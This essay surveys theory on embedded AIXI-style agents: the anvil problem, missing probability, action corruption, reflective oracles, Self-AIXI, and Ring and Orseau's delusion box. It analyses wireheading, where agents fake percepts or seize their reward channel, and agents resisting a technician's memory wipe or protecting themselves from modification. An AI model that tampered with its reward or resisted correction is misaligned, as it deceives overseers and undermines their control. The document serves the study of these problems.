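Martin and colleagues prove a general version. For any risky environment, they define a normalised twin that divides the missing probability among the possible percepts in proportion to their existing probabilities. For the lamp, 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3. Each time the agent survives a step with some risk, the twin gains weight relative to the true environment, and no step the agent survives can reverse this. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimated probability of death on the path it actually takes tends to 0, whatever the real risk.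 This limit result relies on AIXI's simplicity prior and does not hold for every Bayesian mixture. With a constant risk of 10%, hardly any agent would live long enough to get near the limit, but an agent's confidence that it will survive starts growing at the first step.

AIXI can continue to treat an action as dangerous if it never tries it. In the paper's example, the agent can stay where it is, which is always safe, or jump off a cliff, which always kills it. As long as it stays, a world with a deadly cliff and a world with a harmless one predict the same percepts. If AIXI starts by giving each world a probability of 50%, it still does after a million steps of staying. It becomes certain that it will live for ever only because it never jumps.

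A robot with an anvil hanging from a rope over its computer keeps its initial estimate of how dangerous it is to cut the rope. But if the rope might also snap at any moment while the robot sorts screws, each day that it doesn't snap lowers the robot's estimate of that risk.

### Missing probability as ignorance

A program that stops printing may simply have run out of predictions. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death.

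In an informal essay, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth gives two reasons to doubt that missing probability corresponds to death. First, programs are likely to stop after histories that are simple to describe, and many of these involve nothing destructive, so probability can be missing where there is no danger. Second, AIXI can expect its body to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to end, for example when it predicts a dead camera and useless motors.

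On the rival reading, the 10% of programs that print nothing about the lamp make no prediction, so the probability of green lies between 0.6 and 0.7. The agent's belief is then a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, containing every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for choosing between actions. Wyeth and Hutter examine one that takes the worst case:

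$$\oint u\,d\nu \;=\; \min_{p\,\in\,\mathrm{Core}(\nu)}\int u\,dp$$

Here u is the utility function and Core(ν) is the credal set. The left-hand side is the Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability, and the right-hand side is the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. The essay describes a malevolent Murphy who can move the missing probability to any continuation of the history where it went missing.

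For standard AIXI, reading the missing probability as the worst possible continuation gives the same answer as reading it as death. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, which has the same value as death. The two readings disagree if the lowest possible reward is not 0.

Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the history. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. If the ending is treated as death, with reward 0 from then on, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. If the agent instead assumes the lowest possible reward after an ending, which is 1 in this environment, always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 and the agent prefers it.

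Under the worst-case rule, shifting every reward by the same amount also no longer affects the agent's choice. Every distribution in the credal set is proper, so subtracting 1 from each of ten rewards lowers the value of every option by 10. The robot seemed to prefer death to a life worth −4 because it counted death as 0. Under the worst-case rule it would value death at −10 and choose to live.

The choice of reading also matters when a designer replaces AIXI's rewards with another utility function. On the death reading, the designer has to give a utility to every finite history, because any of them might be the last, and can therefore rank an ending above every possible continuation. The worst-case rule cannot express that ranking, but it requires utilities only for infinite histories. The worst-case rule also has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative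 utility function from below, then a program can also approximate its worst-case value from below, whereas the value on the death reading can lack this property, for instance when some rewards are negative.

Continuity here means, roughly, that events far enough in the future make little difference to utility. Without it, there may be no best policy on either reading. Suppose an agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and later rewards are not discounted. It should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

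### Ignorance without pessimism

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't require an agent to expect the worst. A commenter on Wyeth's essay argued for some pessimism on the grounds that AIXI can't control outcomes it knows nothing about, so they are likely to be worse than the ones it works to bring about. Wyeth points out that the prior also favours bad outcomes to some extent, because a short program can follow a simple history and then print its worst continuation. But under similar conditions, an equally short program can print the best one. In a later note, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth treats the mathematics as one piece of evidence that pessimism under ignorance might be natural, and says that its implications need further study.

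The usual alternative is to normalise, as in the safe twin of a risky environment. At each step the agent ignores the programs that make no prediction and rescales the rest. This can improve prediction. Take a sequence in which an adversary chooses every other bit and each remaining bit copies the one before it. Wyeth and Hutter report in their paper on embeddedness failures that AIXI-style prediction without normalisation can fail to learn the copying rule, while the normalised version eventually learns it. But normalising also removes a reason for a robot under an anvil to be careful.

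The table applies all three treatments to the robot that earns 0.5 per step and can cut the rope. Programs with 8/11 of the weight predict that nothing will change after the cut, programs with 1/11 predict the maximum reward, and programs with the remaining 2/11 stop printing.

| Treatment of the missing 2/11 | Value of cutting, rewards from 0 to 1 | Value of cutting, rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
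| Death | 0.45: leaves the rope | −0.36: cuts |
| Ignorance, worst case | 0.45: leaves the rope | −0.55: leaves the rope |
| Ignorance, normalised | 0.56: cuts | −0.44: cuts |
| *Leaving the rope alone* | *0.50* | *−0.50* |

The programs and their weights are the same in every row. Whether the robot destroys itself depends on how we treat programs that print nothing. If we treat them as death, it also depends on where the engineers set zero on the reward scale.

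### How much of the anvil problem this answers

The death reading refutes the claim that AIXI cannot represent its own end at all, because a history that stops is among its hypotheses. With ordinary non-negative rewards, AIXI treats such a history as the worst possible outcome. The worst-case version of the ignorance reading makes AIXI just as cautious without referring to death. Neither reading determines how much probability AIXI will assign to its history ending after the anvil falls.

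Bensinger thought AIXI would assign too little probability to its own death. In the dialogue, Xia proposes adding a DEATH symbol that nothing else can follow, then suggests that halting programs would do the same job. Bensinger replies that a program that continues as before will still be simpler. Xia points out that a learner that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 may well expect 2 and then zeros for ever. Bensinger answers that AIXI would find a sequence ending much stranger than a sequence reaching zero, and compares it to seeing the word "pineapple" after a long series of numbers.

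Even if he is right about simplicity, AIXI won't necessarily cut the rope. A program in which nothing changes gives AIXI no reason to cut it, so the decision depends on whether an ending is more plausible than a large gain. His argument is stronger when the dangerous action brings a small, ordinary benefit. If the program with the ending is 10 bits longer than the one without it, the ending has a probability of about one in a thousand. A robot that earns 0.5 per step would then accept the risk for any lasting raise above roughly 0.0005 per step.

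Bensinger also remarked in the comments that a halting program predicts the end of everything, rather than a world that carries on without AIXI. This makes no difference to an agent that only wants reward, but it matters a great deal to one that wants grey tiles, because it needs to know how many tiles there will be after it is gone.

Both readings apply only where probability is missing. If a technician wipes a robot's memory, its camera keeps sending images and its rewards keep arriving, so a hypothesis that predicts those percepts correctly has no missing probability to interpret.

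## Versions of AIXI that model their own actions

Damage to a robot's computer can change what the robot does while its camera keeps working. People have seen that an electric current through the brain can change someone's behaviour, and have naturally concluded that thinking depends on a physical organ. A robot that reached the same conclusion about its own computer would have a good reason to protect it from falling anvils.

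Whether AIXI can learn this depends on how it behaves off-policy, meaning after a history that contains actions it would not have chosen. Cole Wyeth proposed a small change to how AIXI's definition handles such histories, which greatly changes what the agent can learn.

### Brain surgery on a robot

A robot can push a left lever, which gives a reward of 1, or a right lever, which gives nothing. It can see its own arm and a lamp, which is green on half the turns and red on the rest. Engineers have attached electrodes to its computer. The electrodes do nothing when the lamp is green, but when it is red they reverse the command on its way to the arm, so a robot that chooses the left lever pushes the right one. Wyeth calls such interference action corruption.

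Under the usual off-policy rule, AIXI accepts the history, including any altered actions, and acts optimally from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a dumb friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. The friend's bad choices are not part of the game's rules, so the new player has no reason to worry about them.

Wyeth's version ignores the actions that actually occurred. It works out from its percepts alone what it would have done at each step:

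$$a^*_t = \pi\big(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}\big)$$

Here π is AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, and the e's are the percepts. The first choice depends on no earlier choices or percepts, the second depends on the first choice and the first percept, and so on up to the present. The agent then acts as if this reconstructed history were the real one. It can still see what its arm did, because the percept includes the camera image.

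| Lamp | Robot's choice | What the arm does | Reward | Action in ordinary AIXI's history | Action in Wyeth's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | left | left | 1 | left | left |
| Red | left | right | 0 | right | left |

In ordinary AIXI's history, the arm has always done what the agent chose. A program in which the red lamp reverses the agent's choices predicts that choosing right will move the arm left. The second row contradicts this, so ordinary AIXI discards the one hypothesis that describes the surgery correctly. It keeps choosing left, and its average reward stays at 0.5.

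Wyeth's version discards the hypothesis that the arm always obeys. After a few turns with a red lamp, it starts choosing right whenever the lamp is red. The electrodes change this to left, and the agent's average reward approaches 1.

Wyeth proved a general form of this result. Let μ be the true environment, and let f be the rule by which something alters the agent's actions. Let μ_f be a second environment that has the alteration built into it, so that it receives the intended action, applies f, and then responds as μ would. Then

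$$V_{\mu}^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}} \;=\; V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi}$$

The left side is the value that Wyeth's version gets in the true environment while f corrupts its actions. The right side is the value that ordinary AIXI gets in μ_f, where nothing interferes with its choices. The proof uses the fact that Wyeth's version chooses its actions based only on its percepts. After the same percepts, both agents therefore attempt the same action, f alters it with the same probabilities, and μ responds in the same way. So the two agents receive every sequence of percepts with the same probability.

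If a program can compute both μ and f, then μ_f is in AIXI's hypothesis class. AIXI can therefore learn the corruption as another rule of its environment, much as a player can learn that a friend in another room sometimes hacks the game controller. Wyeth concludes that his version deals optimally with computable action corruption. As with AIXI in general, this optimality is weak because it is relative to the prior. An agent whose prior makes it dogmatically sure of hell will not learn much from surgery.

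### From electrodes to anvils

Seeing a lamp reverse the arm teaches the robot little about anvils, since the shortest explanation may involve only the lamp. The engineers would have to vary the surgery, for example by disturbing different wires and chips, until the shortest program that predicts the results simulates the computer's circuits and their effect on the arm. If the robot also knows what anvils do to circuits, the same program predicts that an anvil would permanently corrupt the robot's actions, perhaps with a reward of 0 for ever, so the robot has a strong reason to leave the rope alone.

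The agent doesn't have to believe that its choices come from the computer in order to protect the device. It falsely believes that each choice is made somewhere outside the world and reaches the arm through a fragile device, and this is enough to make it protect that device.

Wyeth argues informally that the robot would not conclude that its choices never matter, because no program can compute what AIXI does, so the robot's hypotheses cannot include a perfect simulation of its computer. Such a simulation would predict the arm's movements whether or not anyone interferes, leaving nothing for the agent's choice to explain. The recomputed choice predicts the arm exactly when the electrodes are off, and an imperfect physical simulation does better when they are on, so the agent, in Wyeth's words, "believes it has free will exactly when it has free will". If the simulation gives each movement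 a probability of 0.9 with the electrodes off, then after 100 such movements the hypothesis that the choice controls the arm has gained a factor of about 38,000 over it.

The argument depends on guidance from engineers, who must both show the robot how the outside world works and harmlessly tamper with its computer before it gets powerful arms. It also depends on a very good approximation of AIXI. A real machine would choose worse actions when it had less computing power. After an upgrade, it might recompute its past, find that its old actions differ from those it would now choose, and attribute the difference to corruption. Wyeth suspects that some approximations would then conclude that acquiring more computing power reduces corruption, but has not been able to prove it.

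The recomputation also requires an intact record of percepts. The rule f changes actions but not memory, so the theorem does not cover a technician who wipes the robot's memory. The agent learns about its computer only through interference that affects its performance. Wyeth thinks the agent may be unable to infer that it is part of the universe just from seeing that computers exist, though he is not sure this would ever matter in practice.

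Hutter had long argued to Wyeth that AIXI would not drop the anvil, citing the survival of human dualists. They disagreed for some time, until they found that they had been assuming slightly different off-policy behaviour. Wyeth's result partly supports Hutter's view, since it shows that a dualist can learn to look after its brain if it compares what it chose with what its body did. It cannot learn this under the usual off-policy rule, so whether dualism is harmless depends on a rule that AIXI's formula does not specify.

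Wyeth suggests that people may be closer to his version than to ordinary AIXI. We remember hearing our words and seeing our hands move, but these are memories of percepts. A separate record of the decisions behind those words and movements is much harder to find, and we may reconstruct the decisions afterwards. Wyeth calls this argument far from rigorous, but it motivates a more radical option, which is to stop treating actions as special and predict them along with everything else.

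### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to make AIXI model its own actions is to apply Solomonoff's universal prior to the whole history of actions and percepts. Each hypothesis then predicts what the agent will do as well as what it will see. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. To evaluate an action, it predicts percepts given the history and the fact that it takes this action. It then plans through the tree of possible futures as AIXI does.

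Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it gives equal probability to two universes. In the rich universe, agents like it press button B 80% of the time, and every press of either button pays 1. In the poor universe, they press B 20% of the time, and no press pays anything. The choice of button doesn't affect the payment in either universe. But pressing B raises the probability joint AIXI assigns to the rich universe to 0.8, while pressing A lowers it to 0.2, so it presses B. Ordinary AIXI would be indifferent, because it treats actions as inputs that provide no evidence about which universe it is in.

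Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what it indicates as well as what it causes, whereas causal decision theory counts only what it causes. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a variant of joint AIXI that keeps the same hypotheses but judges them only by how well they predict percepts. This variant would be indifferent between the two buttons.

Joint AIXI's hypotheses cover everything in its history, but the true hypothesis is not among them, because its actions come from a maximisation over its own beliefs, and that maximisation is harder to compute than any of the programs in those beliefs. No standard theorem shows how well it will learn from a history that it partly produces. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

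The test environment uses the copying rule that prediction without normalisation can fail to learn. The agent outputs 0 or 1, and the reward equals that output. Ordinary AIXI learns this whatever actions it takes. If the copying program has a weight of 1/1024, AIXI's probability for the full sequence of correct rewards never falls below roughly 1/1024, so its total prediction error is limited. For joint AIXI, there is a sequence of actions along which the corresponding probability falls to 0. Along that sequence, its predictions never converge to certainty that the next reward will match its action.

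Normalising the predictions removes this failure, whatever the actions are, in any deterministic environment in AIXI's class that never stops producing percepts.

Together, the two results show that the unnormalised predictor fails because it keeps giving some probability to receiving no further percept. It cannot keep believing in the wrong reward, since the normalised version always learns. Suppose that at some step the unnormalised predictor gives 0.7 to the correct reward and 0.001 to the wrong one, leaving 0.299 unassigned. Normalisation raises the probability of the correct reward to more than 0.998. If the missing probability is interpreted as the probability of death, joint AIXI would keep assigning probability to its own death in an environment that only copies bits.

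Neither result settles how joint AIXI would behave. No program can compute the harmful sequence of actions, and joint AIXI's own policy may never produce it. If the agent chose 1 at every step, which is the best thing to do here, the whole history would be computable and the predictor would learn it quickly. The positive result covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, but choosing well also requires sound predictions of what would follow the actions it rejects. Nor does the result extend to noisy environments. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it holds there, but the question remains open.

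### A machine that contradicts its oracle

Researchers had studied a different remedy since 2015, partly because they expected joint AIXI to fail. They enlarged the hypothesis class until it contained the agent. This is difficult because an agent could seemingly consult any device meant to predict every agent and then do the opposite of what it predicted.

Meulemans and colleagues illustrate the problem with a "liar" machine, which prints either 0 or 1. The machine has access to its own description and to an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions about what machines will do. It queries the oracle on whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always answers yes is wrong because the machine then never prints 1, and one that always answers no is wrong because the machine then always prints 1.

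A reflective oracle avoids contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability in question exactly equals the threshold. It must answer yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower.

If the oracle says yes to the liar with probability x, the machine prints 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is less than 1/2, the machine prints 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle should always say yes, and x would have to be 1. If x is more than 1/2, the same reasoning requires x to be 0. Only x = 1/2 is consistent. The machine's probability of printing 1 then equals the threshold, so the oracle is allowed to answer randomly and can keep saying yes with probability 1/2, which makes 1/2 a fixed point of the rule.

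The general definition also has to cover machines that run for ever without printing anything. For every machine T and every input, there must be a number q with

$$P(T\text{ prints }1)\;\le\;q\;\le\;1-P(T\text{ prints }0)$$

When the oracle is asked whether T's probability of printing 1 is greater than p, it answers yes if p is below q and no if p is above q, and it may randomise if p equals q. If T prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise prints nothing, q can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle in effect divides the remaining probability of 0.2 between 1 and 0, and the definition doesn't specify how.

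A program with access to the oracle can find q by repeated halving. It uses the oracle to compare q with 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and ten queries narrow q down to about one part in a thousand. The program never has to simulate T, so a machine can predict itself this way without getting stuck in an endless series of self-simulations.

Reflective AIXI's hypotheses are programs with access to such an oracle. The oracle also lets a program carry out reflective AIXI's planning, so the worlds it considers include ones that contain the agent. The adversary that rules out a program for ordinary AIXI predicts its actions exactly. But reflective AIXI can randomise, so an adversary with access to the oracle can learn only the probabilities of its actions.

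The game of matching pennies is a small example of this. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses, yet a Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless heads and tails have exactly the same value to it, which would normally be a remarkable coincidence. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, the oracle can make the two values exactly equal because it is free to fill in missing probability. Bayesian players who care almost only about the next reward then come to play heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

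No program can answer all of a reflective oracle's questions outright, but Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can make a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, though nobody can tell at any point how close it is. The 2025 paper extends this to games with any finite number of possible moves. It also shows that some limit-computable strategies work in every computable game, even when the players don't know the rules or, at first, that other players exist. Over time, the probability that each player is close to a best reply approaches 1.

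These strategies rely on Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. This is a good way to discover that button B pays 10, but a bad way to learn about anvils, because the agent may eventually draw a hypothesis that favours cutting the rope.

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, with a better computability result than anyone has shown for exact AIXI. Its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation. An agent with unlimited computation gains nothing from a faster processor, so it is unclear how the theory applies to a machine that improves itself. There are also many reflective oracles, and none stands out as the right one, so reflective AIXI is a family of agents. The choice of oracle is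 therefore arbitrary, which seems tolerable for a single agent that uses one oracle for itself and its surroundings but matters more when several agents need to share the oracle.

### Self-AIXI learns what it will do

AIXI plans on the assumption that it will make the best choice at every later step. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined an agent that predicts its later choices instead. Self-AIXI has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment, which it updates on its percepts, and another about its own policy, which it updates on its actions. At each step it picks the action with the highest expected reward, on the assumption that its future self will behave as the second mixture predicts:

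$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

Here ξ is the mixture of environments and ζ is the mixture of policies. Q is the expected discounted reward from taking action a after history h and following ζ from then on.

The two-press box, in which A pays 4 and B has a one-in-three chance of always paying 10, shows what difference this makes. AIXI starts with B because it expects to use what it learns. Suppose Self-AIXI thinks its second press is equally likely to be either button. It then has no reason to try B for information, since it does not expect to use what it would learn. Starting with A is worth about 7.67 and starting with B only 7, so it starts with A. If it instead expects to press the better button 90% of the time, starting with A is worth about 7.93 and starting with B about 8.87, so it starts with B. It starts with B whenever it expects to choose the better button more than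 two-thirds of the time.

This expectation can improve over a longer life. By the agent's own estimate, each action it takes is at least as good as the average of those ζ predicted. As these actions enter the history, ζ learns to predict slightly better behaviour, which raises the value of actions that depend on behaving well later. Catt and colleagues compare the process to MuZero, a game-playing program that trains its policy to predict the results of its own search. They also tested rough approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five small environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

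Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under two assumptions, one of which is that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among the policies it considers. This is the missing-hypothesis problem again, applied to policies. In 2025, both *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* and Meulemans and colleagues solved it by giving the policies access to a reflective oracle.

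The other assumption is that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, one bad move must not leave it much further from optimal play than its own next move would. The expected shortfall after the worst possible next action, divided by the expected shortfall after the agent's own, must stay below 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor. The shortfall after the worst action can therefore be at most about 11% larger at γ = 0.9 and about 1% larger at γ = 0.99, so the condition is stricter for more far-sighted agents. Catt and colleagues conjecture that it holds apart from some exotic cases. The 2025 paper calls it slightly unnatural and notes that nobody has shown that it holds for any choice of policies and environments.

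With the electrodes in place, Self-AIXI's history would contain the altered actions, so it would come to believe that it follows a policy of pushing the wrong lever under a red lamp. Unlike Wyeth's version, it would not learn to compensate by choosing right. But it would expect to behave badly whenever the lamp is red, and would give up some reward to keep the lamp green. It could even represent the memory wipe that AIXI misjudges, because under some of its candidate policies it forgets where the battery is after the technician's visit and searches the drawers again. If it gave those policies enough weight, it would turn the technician down. The convergence theorem does not apply here, since it assumes that every recorded action is the agent's own choice.

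Self-AIXI's model of the world leaves out any connection between its policy and everything else, so it treats its actions as evidence about itself but not about its environment. If a second robot in the workshop runs the same program, Self-AIXI can learn to predict both robots, but it cannot use what it knows about one to predict the other.

### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. In their framework, Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, each universe the agent considers is a single program that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts, as in joint AIXI. Unlike in joint AIXI, the programs can also consult an oracle, so the agent's hypotheses include a universe that contains the agent. Its predictions about its surroundings and itself therefore converge to the truth.

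Programs that share parts have a shorter joint description, so the simplicity prior gives more weight to universes in which other agents resemble the one making the predictions. This changes how the agent plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. If the agent assigns probability 0.9 to the copy making the same choice as it does, its expected score is 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that regards the copy's move as independent of its own always expects to do better by defecting.

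The framework can use a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor. A reflective oracle answers queries about any machine, while the inductor answers queries only about the agent's own mixture of universes, such as whether that mixture gives the next bit a probability above 0.3 of being 1. The mixture contains programs that consult the inductor, so the inductor's existence again depends on a fixed point, which Meulemans and colleagues prove exists. The inductor leaves missing probability unassigned instead of filling it in arbitrarily. But all agents that use it must share the same prior, and every program must have a preset limit on its queries before each bit of output, which rules out planning over an unlimited future.

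Treating actions as evidence makes dogmatic beliefs harder to escape. An ordinary AIXI with a dogmatic prior believes that cutting the rope leads to hell. An embedded agent can believe that cutting the rope is evidence that it lives in a universe where rewards are low, even if the cutting has no effect on the rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make exactly that policy the agent's best response.

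Meulemans and colleagues' agent that plans fully has a model of its own behaviour, but when it looks for the best policy, it replaces that model with whichever policy it is evaluating. Like AIXI, it therefore assumes that it will choose well at every later step with its memory intact, and it would undervalue that memory. Meulemans and colleagues also define agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead and use the self-model for everything after that. These agents could take a memory wipe into account.

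All the agents in the framework are incomputable, and Meulemans and colleagues think any practical approximation would probably fall outside its own hypothesis class again. They leave open how much of the benefit would survive approximation and how an embedded agent could safely change its own algorithm or goals.

### An agent made of bits on the tape

Even when the universe produces the agent's actions, the agent still has separate, designated channels for output and percepts. *Space-time embedded intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) had gone further more than a decade earlier, describing an intelligence that is computed by its environment, can be modified by it, and must work within its limits of time and space.

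Orseau and Ring make the agent part of its environment in two steps. First the agent shares its storage with the environment, so anything in the world can overwrite its program or memories. Then the environment also performs the agent's computation. In the most extreme version, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that runs the universe. An anvil that scrambles those bits and a technician who erases some of them both make ordinary changes to the tape, so neither needs special treatment.

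A theory of this kind has no max operator representing a choice the agent is sure to make later. The universe computes the agent's action at noon from the bits that are left at noon. The natural question for whoever builds the agent is then which starting bits lead to the best expected results. The builder still needs a probability distribution over universes and a measure of which results are better, and the builder's own reasoning stays outside the model.

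The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research organisation, published a working paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this framework. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) calls the framework a better fit for the real world than the traditional separation of agent and environment, but warns that an agent which regards its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment may run into problems of self-reference. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the extreme version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Wyeth's off-policy rule, at the opposite extreme, keeps nearly all of AIXI, including the false belief that choices come from outside the world, and it specifies exactly what the robot with the electrodes will do.

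## The delusion box: an agent that controls its own sensors

AIXI misjudges a memory wipe because its hypotheses leave something out, but an agent can also fail when it understands its situation perfectly. Suppose a robot earns reward for what its camera shows, and it can hold a photograph of a finished job in front of the lens. AIXI's hypotheses include ordinary programs that describe the lens, the photograph and the resulting reward. The better AIXI learns them, the more likely it is to hold up the photograph.

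Researchers call this behaviour wireheading. In 1954, Olds and Milner implanted electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats stimulated themselves compulsively instead of looking for food. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not rely on that channel to train it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau turned a similar idea into a general model and asked whether agents with other utility functions would do better.

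### An action that includes a program

Ring and Orseau split the world into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment is what an onlooker would call the real world, such as the workshop and the screws. Its percepts pass through the box on their way to the agent. Each action has two parts:

$$a_t=\langle d_t,\;a^{\text{in}}_t\rangle,\qquad e_t=d_t\big(e^{\text{in}}_t\big)$$

Here $d_t$ is a program that the agent sends to the box, and $a^{\text{in}}_t$ is the action that the inner environment responds to. The inner environment produces the percept $e^{\text{in}}_t$, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result, $e_t$. The box starts with a program that leaves percepts unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the box's program.

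A robot that sorts screws might see a messy tray and receive a reward of 0.2. If it sends the delusion box the program "set the reward to 1", it still sees the messy tray but receives a reward of 1. With a longer program, it sees a tidy tray as well. The box stands for any way an agent can alter its own inputs, from putting a photograph in front of the lens to changing the hardware that delivers reward.

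### Four agents with a box

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan as AIXI does. The agents differ only in their utility functions and in how much weight they give to later steps.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Weight of later steps | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | Equal, up to a fixed number of steps ahead | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal (once at most), otherwise 0 | Halves with each step | Yes |
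| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the latest percept correctly, otherwise 0 | Equal, up to a fixed number of steps ahead | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the total prior weight of the hypotheses that still fit its history | Only one step, a fixed distance ahead, counts | Not consistently |

For the reward-seeker, let P be the probability it gives to having a box, and let r be the average reward per step that it expects in a world with a box if it doesn't use it. If the box exists, using it brings a reward of 1 at every step, so the attempt is worth at least P per step. If the agent leaves the box alone, it expects r in worlds with a box and at most 1 in worlds without one. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most

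$$P\,r+(1-P)\cdot 1 \;=\; 1-P(1-r)$$

The agent will certainly use the box once P exceeds this amount, which happens when

$$P>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

With r = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. It rises to about 0.91 when r = 0.9, because an agent that already receives a high reward has less to gain.

This is the latest point at which the agent turns to the box, because the calculation favours honest work. It assumes that honest work earns the maximum reward wherever there is no box and that a failed attempt earns nothing. Suppose instead that honest work earns 0.5 per step whether or not there is a box, the robot has 100 steps left, and a failed attempt loses it one step's reward. Trying the box is then worthwhile even if the probability that there is one is only about 1%.

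The agent might still never become suspicious enough to try. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has already explored enough to make P as high as necessary, whereas AIXI can remain wrong about actions it never takes.

Africa and Ting (2025) prove in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that an agent that knows its box works does best by always tampering. They assume that tampering is always possible and always yields a reward of 1, while honest work yields an average reward of at most r, which is less than 1. With a discount factor γ, constant tampering is worth 1/(1 − γ). One step of honest work, followed by the best possible future, is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 − r less. At r = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, tampering is worth 10 and the alternative at most 9.9. The difference is the same for every discount factor, so even an agent that cares only about its next reward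 will tamper.

The goal-seeker judges success by its observations, so false observations can count as success. Suppose its goal is to see three pictures of a tidy tray in a row. The box can produce them in 3 steps, while tidying the tray takes 10. Since utility halves with each step of delay, the faked success is worth 2^−3 and the real one 2^−10. The agent therefore uses the box if it assigns a probability above 2^−7, which is less than 1%, to the box working.

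The prediction-seeker tries to make as few errors as possible. Each error eliminates at least half the weight of its remaining hypotheses, so it learns simple facts after a few errors and complicated ones after many. If worlds with a box have a total weight of 1/8, about three errors are enough to convince it that it has a box. If the true world is a 1,000-bit program, learning to predict it could take around 1,000 errors. The agent therefore discovers the box long before it understands the workshop. It can then set the box to show a blank screen forever, which it predicts perfectly.

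Both of these agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. The reward-seeker only has to replace one number, its reward. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, but point out that the agent can still reason and still receives information from the world.

The knowledge-seeker gains utility by ruling out hypotheses, and using the box makes that harder. Suppose it considers eight worlds of equal weight, four of which contain a box. If it has the box show a made-up picture, all four of those worlds predict the same picture, so at least half the weight remains and its utility is at most −1/2. If it looks at the workshop instead, the eight worlds may all predict different things, and its utility can rise to −1/8. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for a general artificial intelligence.

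The drawback of this recommendation is that the agent maximises a utility function that assigns value only to information and none to tidy trays. The agent may even value a television showing static as highly as a library, because every bit it cannot predict eliminates about half the remaining weight. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* instead favours computing utility from the agent's model of the world.

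Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments", and offer proofs only where they can. The thresholds for the reward-seeker and the goal-seeker come from short calculations that hold if the agent has explored enough. The argument about prediction relies on an approximate bound on errors. The result for the knowledge-seeker is weaker, since it covers only an agent that already knows its true environment. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly, but do not prove it.

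### When the world can rewrite the agent

In the first model, the agent is immortal and risks nothing by deceiving itself. Ring and Orseau then move its code into the inner environment, where the world can read and change it. An infinitely fast device outside the world runs whatever code is there. The agent's action now has a third part, the code it proposes for the next step, and the environment returns the code that will actually run.

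The agent then values an action a after a history h by

$$v(h,a)=\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid ha)\,\big[\,w\,u(h')+v\big(h',\,c(h')\big)\big]$$

Here ρ is the agent's belief about the next percept, w is the weight of that step, h′ is the history with the new action and percept added, and c is the code that the environment returns. AIXI's formula would have a max in place of c(h′). This agent works out what the code in place later would choose, instead of assuming that it will choose well, so it can foresee that a technician will turn it into a worse agent.

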